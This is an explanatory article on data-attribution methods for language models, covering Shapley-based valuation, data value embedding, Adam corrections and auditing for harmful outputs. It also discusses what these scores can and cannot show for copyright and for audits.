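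One of their examples explains the failure. Three clients have data for a test that covers three subjects equally. In the first case, each client has data on a different subject, so any two of them cover two thirds of the test. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have the same data on two subjects, and client 3 has data on the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But in the second case, clients 1 and 3 cover the whole test, while clients 1 and 2 still cover only two thirds. A buyer who sees only the three scores can't tell which pair to choose.

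Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen with any list of Shapley values and any two different sets of data. Without more information about the utility, no rule based only on the scores can guarantee a better choice than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and real datasets have more structure. But it means that a good result from removing the lowest-scored data is not evidence that keeping only the highest-scored data would work.

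A later paper, *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the Shapley values but changes how they are combined. It explains that overall accuracy mixes many different tasks, so a single score can't show which of them an example helps with. Its method, NASH, calculates separate Shapley values for each validation question, then selects examples one by one, giving less credit for help with questions that earlier choices already cover. In the second case above, this would favor client 3 once client 1 had been selected. Tian and colleagues report that NASH makes selection substantially better with little extra computation. In-Run Data Shapley can also produce a separate score for each query, so it could probably supply the values for a method like this.

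The evidence that In-Run Data Shapley is used in practice is still Wang's own report that Google has adopted it. Wang presented the method at a Google seminar in New York in July 2025, and also writes in the CV that a second paper, on whether small training runs can guide the choice of data for large ones, influenced Google's data work. Wang was well placed to know, but Google does not seem to have publicly confirmed the adoption.

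### Finding the source of a rewritten text

To support their argument about copyright, Wang and colleagues took three passages from the training data, which were a Wikipedia article about a Malaysian band, a CNN article about Barack Obama's election and a Princeton web page about the industrial production of ammonia. They had GPT-4 write four kinds of text from each passage. They used each text as a query and checked where its original passage ranked among about 320,000 training texts. For comparison, they included BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

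| Query | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a related topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In the last row, the query based on the band article was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz, with none of the band's names in it. On average, In-Run Data Shapley ranked the originals of such queries in the top 0.05%, while BM25 ranked them far lower. For the heavier paraphrases, which kept names and song titles, BM25 did much better than either attribution method. That second result matters in copyright disputes, which are more likely to concern close rewriting than a shared topic.

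With only three passages, the gap between 141.6 and 292 could easily be chance. The comparison was also not quite even. Wang and colleagues say in the preprint that they computed the influence function only on GPT-2's last linear layers. They criticize the same restriction in Pruthi and co-authors' work because it may bias the scores. Some of the related texts were also less independent than the violinist story. The CNN article opens on the morning after Obama's win, GPT-4's text on the legalization of same-sex marriage opens on the morning after the Supreme Court's decision, and both openings include a New York Times headline. The scores may reflect this shared structure as well as the topic.

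A different test in the preprint gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues took queries from one part of the Pile at a time and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts came from the same part. For code from GitHub, the count using first-order scores was 30.5 times what would be expected by chance, compared with 18.8 times for BM25. For American legal documents, it was 14.6 times chance, compared with 72.6 times for BM25. For philosophy papers, first-order scores did worse than chance.

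Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an independent group, got much worse ranks in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, where they repeated the paraphrase experiment with a smaller model and about 1,000 training texts. On average, Wang's method ranked the source 150th for paraphrases, 233rd for related topics, and 166th even when the query contained part of the source word for word. Ding and colleagues blame a mismatch between the formula, which assumes plain gradient steps, and Adam, the optimizer most developers use. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam and found the source at once in the easy cases. Model size and the amount of training may also matter.

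### From contribution to payment

Wang and colleagues conclude that the owners of training data should get some share of the royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. Their experiment supports the claim that a text can help a model predict something that doesn't copy it. But their conclusion also requires the premise that whoever contributes in this way is owed money, which people don't usually accept elsewhere. A novelist owes nothing to the writers whose books taught them to write, however much those books contributed. The Shapley axioms don't supply this premise either, because they determine how to divide a sum but not whether anyone has to pay it.

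The experiment also doesn't show how much an owner would get, because it reports ranks and most of the underlying scores were close to zero. If the source of a related text ranks 142nd, the owners of the 141 texts above it have a stronger claim by the same measure.

Some of the developer's technical choices would also affect the payments. In Wang and colleagues' training settings, the learning rate varies between 0.0006 and 0.00006 after an initial warm-up, so the same match between two gradients can bring a payment ten times as large at one point in training as at another. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, argue more generally that Shapley scores depend on many decisions that have little to do with the learning task, and that this threatens the scores' claim to fairness.

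The legal reply is that copyright protects an author's expression but not the topic. US federal judge William Alsup applied this principle to language models in a June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. They objected that Anthropic's model, Claude, had learned from the creative elements of their books. Alsup answered that a person may read the classics, absorb them and write in a blend of their styles without infringing, because copyright doesn't cover concepts and methods. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. On this view, the band article's writer has no copyright claim over the violinist story, whatever the attribution score.

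Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence. He took a different view of the harm, and thought that training could be unlawful if the model flooded the market with competing works, even ones that copied nothing. The US Copyright Office had taken a similar position in a report the month before. This gives copyright owners a possible claim over outputs that don't resemble their work, but the claim depends on lost sales, which attribution doesn't measure. A romance novel that was one of thousands in the training data might contribute almost nothing to the model and still lose most of its readers to books the model generates.

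How the developer obtained and copied the works also matters legally. The score is irrelevant to that question, because the developer copied the lowest-scoring text as completely as the highest-scoring text. Alsup's fair use ruling did not cover the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, regardless of how much each book had influenced Claude.

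## Tracing an output after training and testing the trace

Suppose a company has been selling access to a chatbot for six months when a user reports that it explained how to make a poison. An auditor wants to know which training texts led to that answer. In-Run Data Shapley doesn't suit this case because it needs the query in advance, or at least copies of the model saved during training.

Data value embedding stores a list of numbers for each training text. When a query arrives after training, a program can use these numbers to score every text against that query without retraining the model.

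Wang does not seem to have published an experiment that traces a harmful output. In the data value embedding paper, Wang and colleagues came closest when they searched for bad training data by looking at the Pile texts with the most negative scores. They found configuration files full of numbers, binary data written out as text, identically worded math problems, and an article about data privacy with hardly any punctuation. These texts are low in quality but not dangerous. The case for using the method on harmful outputs therefore depends on indirect evidence, mainly how well its scores predict the effect of removing a text.

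### Following one text through the rest of training

Influence functions also allow queries after training. Wang objects that they don't account for when the model saw a text, including whether it was in pretraining or later fine-tuning, so identical texts always get identical scores. Wang and colleagues show that the influence function approximates a text's average score over all the positions it could have had in the training order, but only if the learning rate is constant and the model hardly changes during training.

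TRAK also takes its gradients from finished models, so it too gives identical texts identical scores. The objection is weaker here because TRAK normally averages over several models. If each model saw the data in a different order, a text has no single position, and it makes sense to ask about its average contribution. But the auditor is asking about one particular model, and for that purpose the objection applies to TRAK as well.

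The trajectory-specific leave-one-out score takes the order into account. It asks what would have happened if the developer had left a text $z$ out of one training step and then carried on with the same batches in the same order. If $\theta_T$ is the finished model and $\theta'_T$ is the model that would have resulted without $z$ at that step, the score is

$$\ell(\theta'_T, z_q) - \ell(\theta_T, z_q).$$

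A positive score means the text made the query output more likely. Satoshi Hara and co-authors introduced this quantity in 2019. Calculating it exactly requires repeating the rest of the training run for every text, so Wang and colleagues estimate it.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1, and the curvature of the loss is 2, so the gradient rises by 2 whenever the parameter rises by 1. Suppose also that leaving out a text makes the parameter 0.3 higher. At the next step the gradient is 0.6 higher, so training moves the parameter down by an extra 0.06, and the difference shrinks to 0.24. Each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8 again. After ten steps it is about 0.032, or 10.7% of the original. If the query's gradient in the finished model is 2, the score is about 0.064.

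For a model with many parameters, the data value embedding of a text used at step $s$ is

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s \Bigl[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Bigr] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z).$$

The learning rate $\eta_s$ times the gradient is the text's original push on the parameters. Each factor in the product corresponds to the 0.8 for one later step. $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The score is the dot product of $e_s(z)$ with the query's gradient in the finished model. Only this dot product uses the query, so the developer can calculate the embeddings without knowing it.

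The Hessians are too large to multiply, so Wang and colleagues approximate each one using the gradients of the texts in its batch. A text's embedding then equals its original push minus a share of every later text's embedding. The share is larger when the two texts' gradients are similar. An early text about quantum computing, for instance, loses influence if many later texts cover the same subject. A program can calculate all the embeddings by working backward from the last step.

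This brings back the problem with duplicates that led Wang to prefer the Shapley value to leave-one-out. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and ten copies of a dangerous text each move it a fifth of the remaining way to 1. It ends at about 0.89. With one copy fewer it would have ended at about 0.87, so each copy gets credit for a change of only 0.027. These credits add up to 0.27, but removing all ten copies would have lowered the parameter by 0.89. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up embeddings to score a whole dataset and warn that this may be less accurate than scoring single texts. For an auditor the error could be serious, because a text that appears many times may be the one the model learned best.

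### Accuracy, cost and timing

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on a tenth of the images, then retrained it for each of 100 images with that image left out and the batches in the same order. They left the image out of either the last pass through the data or every pass. The estimates agreed well with retraining, while influence functions showed little or no correlation with it. For a second type of network, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.818 for the last pass and 0.682 for all passes. MNIST was an easy case, though, because they could use complete gradients for the first network and trained both networks by plain gradient descent, as the formula assumes.

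They also compared the method with TRAK, on a network trained on 1,000 photographs, a tenth of which had wrong labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, data value embedding scored 0.667 at finding the wrong labels and TRAK scored 0.511. But TRAK was run with only one trained model, and it often needs several. A simple nearest-neighbor method scored highest, at 0.760.

To measure speed and storage, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and compared data value embedding with LoGra, a 2024 version of influence functions that they describe as the most efficient so far. After training, data value embedding processed 668 texts a second and LoGra 42, because LoGra has to calculate a new gradient for every text from the finished model. The 668 figure excludes the work of recording gradients during training, although Wang and colleagues say this need not slow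 training down if the program writes to disk in the background. Both methods answered queries at the same speed and took up about 170 gigabytes of disk space, so the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes at the same settings.

The scores from this run fell into three phases. Texts from the very start of training had a large influence on the final model. A long stretch of low influence followed, and then influence rose gradually toward the end. Wang and colleagues explain that gradients are large at the start and soon become much smaller, so later training doesn't erase the first texts' effects. Texts from the middle arrive when gradients are already small, and similar later texts take over much of their influence. The last texts keep more of their influence because little training follows them.

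They tested this by choosing better batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. This gave 96% of the improvement from choosing them throughout training, with less than a fifth of the extra computation. When they continued training an existing GPT-2 model on the Pile, however, influence did not rise at the end.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and used an exact copy of a training text about a military video game as the query. After the first pass, a text about the history of war ranked first. The original ranked first after the second and third passes. Wang and colleagues say that the original had fallen in the low-influence middle phase during the first pass. They may be right, since other texts could have taught the model the same things by then. But the ranking could also be an error in the estimate, and they don't report retraining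 without the original to find out. In either case, an auditor can't assume that the top-ranked text is the one the model is repeating.

### Models trained with Adam

Both of Wang's 2024 methods assume plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter by the learning rate times its gradient. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If one parameter's gradient stays at 100 and another's stays at 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

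As a result, a dot product of ordinary gradients gives too much weight to some parameters and too little to others. A text's gradient also stays in the running averages after its own step and affects later steps. Wang and colleagues knew that their formula did not fit Adam, but wrote that plain gradient descent had worked well as a substitute in their experiments.

In May 2026 Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error this causes. Wang is the fifth of the paper's seven authors. They trained models with AdamW, removed individual examples from single steps, and compared the real changes in loss with the predictions of data value embedding and of a corrected version that follows AdamW's own updates. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

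| Model and data | Learning rate | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

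The correction helps in every row, but some of the corrected scores are still poor. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of a removal as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Wang's original Pythia run had a peak learning rate of 0.0003, three times the highest in the GPT-2 tests, so its scores may have been less accurate than any GPT-2 score in the table.

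These tests were also very short. The GPT-2 runs had at most 96 steps and the Llama runs 64, and each correlation for these two models covers 50 training examples. In a real pretraining run, tens of thousands of steps follow an early text. This weakens the evidence for the first of the three phases, which depends on the scores for those early texts. The batch-selection experiment is better evidence that the early phase matters, because it measured the final model directly.

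Ding and colleagues found a similar problem with In-Run Data Shapley. When the model trained with Adam, the uncorrected scores had a Pearson correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions. Their corrected version reached more than 0.99 while keeping about 95% of normal training speed. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, not their ranks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

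### Finding toxic texts

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the auditor's task. The researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and trained language models on the mixture. They then gave each attribution method other unsafe examples as queries and checked whether it ranked the unsafe training texts near the top. They did not test TRAK or either of Wang's methods, but several of the methods they did test compare gradients in a similar way.

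On the largest model, Llama 3.1-8B, the best gradient method was LESS, which scored 0.627, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the texts without using gradients, scored 0.989. Jiao and colleagues then made the task harder by adding training examples in which an assistant refuses a toxic request. These refusals look much like the unsafe texts but teach the opposite behavior. LESS fell to 0.372 and the simpler method to 0.585. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

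A developer who wants to remove toxic texts should therefore start with a classifier. An auditor who wants to know which texts affected the model can't rely on one, because a classifier finds texts that look unsafe, whether or not they had an effect, and would miss a harmless-looking text that did. Jiao and colleagues have some evidence that attribution finds real causes. When they removed the 30 texts that LESS ranked highest and retrained, the model became safer. But a developer who mistook refusals for unsafe texts and deleted them could make the model more dangerous.

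Attribution did better at finding the source of a fact. To stop methods from just matching words, Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training texts, for instance replacing Microsoft with Google. On Pythia-1B, LESS, a gradient method, put 50% of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with 38% for the comparison of representations and 31% for BM25, the word-matching formula. On Llama 3.1-8B, the best gradient method did no better on this measure than the much simpler comparison of representations, with both finding about 63%.

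### Longer runs and larger models

Correcting for Adam doesn't solve the problem of long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC in *MathaMAGICal*. MAGIC works backward through the optimizer's actual updates, so it has no mismatch with Adam. Their models had 86 million and 152 million parameters, fewer than Pythia-410M, but one of the runs they tried to attribute lasted 30,518 steps. They trained the models on web text and arithmetic, and checked the scores by removing groups of texts and retraining.

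Over the full run, almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined because the numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies them by more than 10<sup>50</sup>, far beyond what the usual 32-bit format can hold. When Lee and colleagues limited the growth, all the scores became finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, which is close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

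The effect of a text can grow in this way when the curvature is negative. In the one-parameter example, a curvature of −0.045 would multiply the difference by 1.0045 at each step instead of 0.8. Data value embedding approximates the Hessian in a way that never gives negative curvature, so at normal learning rates the effects it estimates can fade or persist but not grow. This probably keeps the estimates manageable but doesn't make them accurate. Nobody seems to have checked data value embedding against retraining over a run of this length.

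Lee and colleagues also found that they could learn almost nothing about one run from the rankings of individual texts in another run on the same data. This isn't a defect for an auditor investigating one model, but it means that a developer can't train a second model with better records and use its scores to explain the first. Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the most influential texts in every run. When Lee and colleagues deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size.

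Other methods work on much larger models because they measure less. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed RISE, which uses only the model's last layer and needs no records from training. They applied it to OLMo-3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. In one test, RISE almost perfectly ranked 438 planted texts containing "howdy!" in a pool of 5,000. When they added a million web documents, only 5.9% of its top ten results were correct, about twice the share with BM25.

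These results don't show that RISE can find which training texts caused an output in a model of that size. Ran and colleagues counted a document as correct if it contained the phrase, so an ordinary text search would have found every one. In the million-document test, the model had not yet been trained on the planted texts, so those texts can't have influenced it. Ran and colleagues showed that texts chosen by RISE are useful for training another model, but they did not remove texts and retrain to see whether the scores predicted the effect.

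### Who can run the audit

What an auditor can do depends on what the developer has kept and is willing to share.

| The auditor has | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Access to the chatbot only | No attribution, because there are no gradients or training texts to compare |
| The model and its training data | Influence functions, RISE, or TRAK with a single model |
| Saved copies from during training as well | Rough versions of both of Wang's methods |
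| Full records from training as well | Data value embedding |

Full records include a compressed gradient for every text at the step that used it, the order of the batches, and the learning rates. The corrected version also needs Adam's running averages, and takes about three times as much memory and computation to work backward through the run. If a developer kept only a few copies of the model, Wang and colleagues suggest treating all the training between one copy and the next as a single step. With 100 copies from a run of 100,000 steps, each such step would stand for 1,000 real ones. They don't report how accurate this is.

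For most commercial models, only the developer has the data and could have kept the records. Outsiders can do more with open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, which publish their training data and recipes. A developer could run the search for an auditor, but the auditor would have to trust that the records were complete and that nobody had removed an embarrassing text. If the developer kept no records, recreating them requires repeating the whole training run with the same data in the same order.

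An auditor with enough access could at least test the result. The developer could return to the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the suspicious text, leave the text out, and train for a few hundred steps to see whether the dangerous answer becomes less likely. This would be stronger evidence than any of the scores because it involves real retraining. It would still miss effects that appear only later in the run, and the developer would have to leave out every copy of the text to rule out duplicates.
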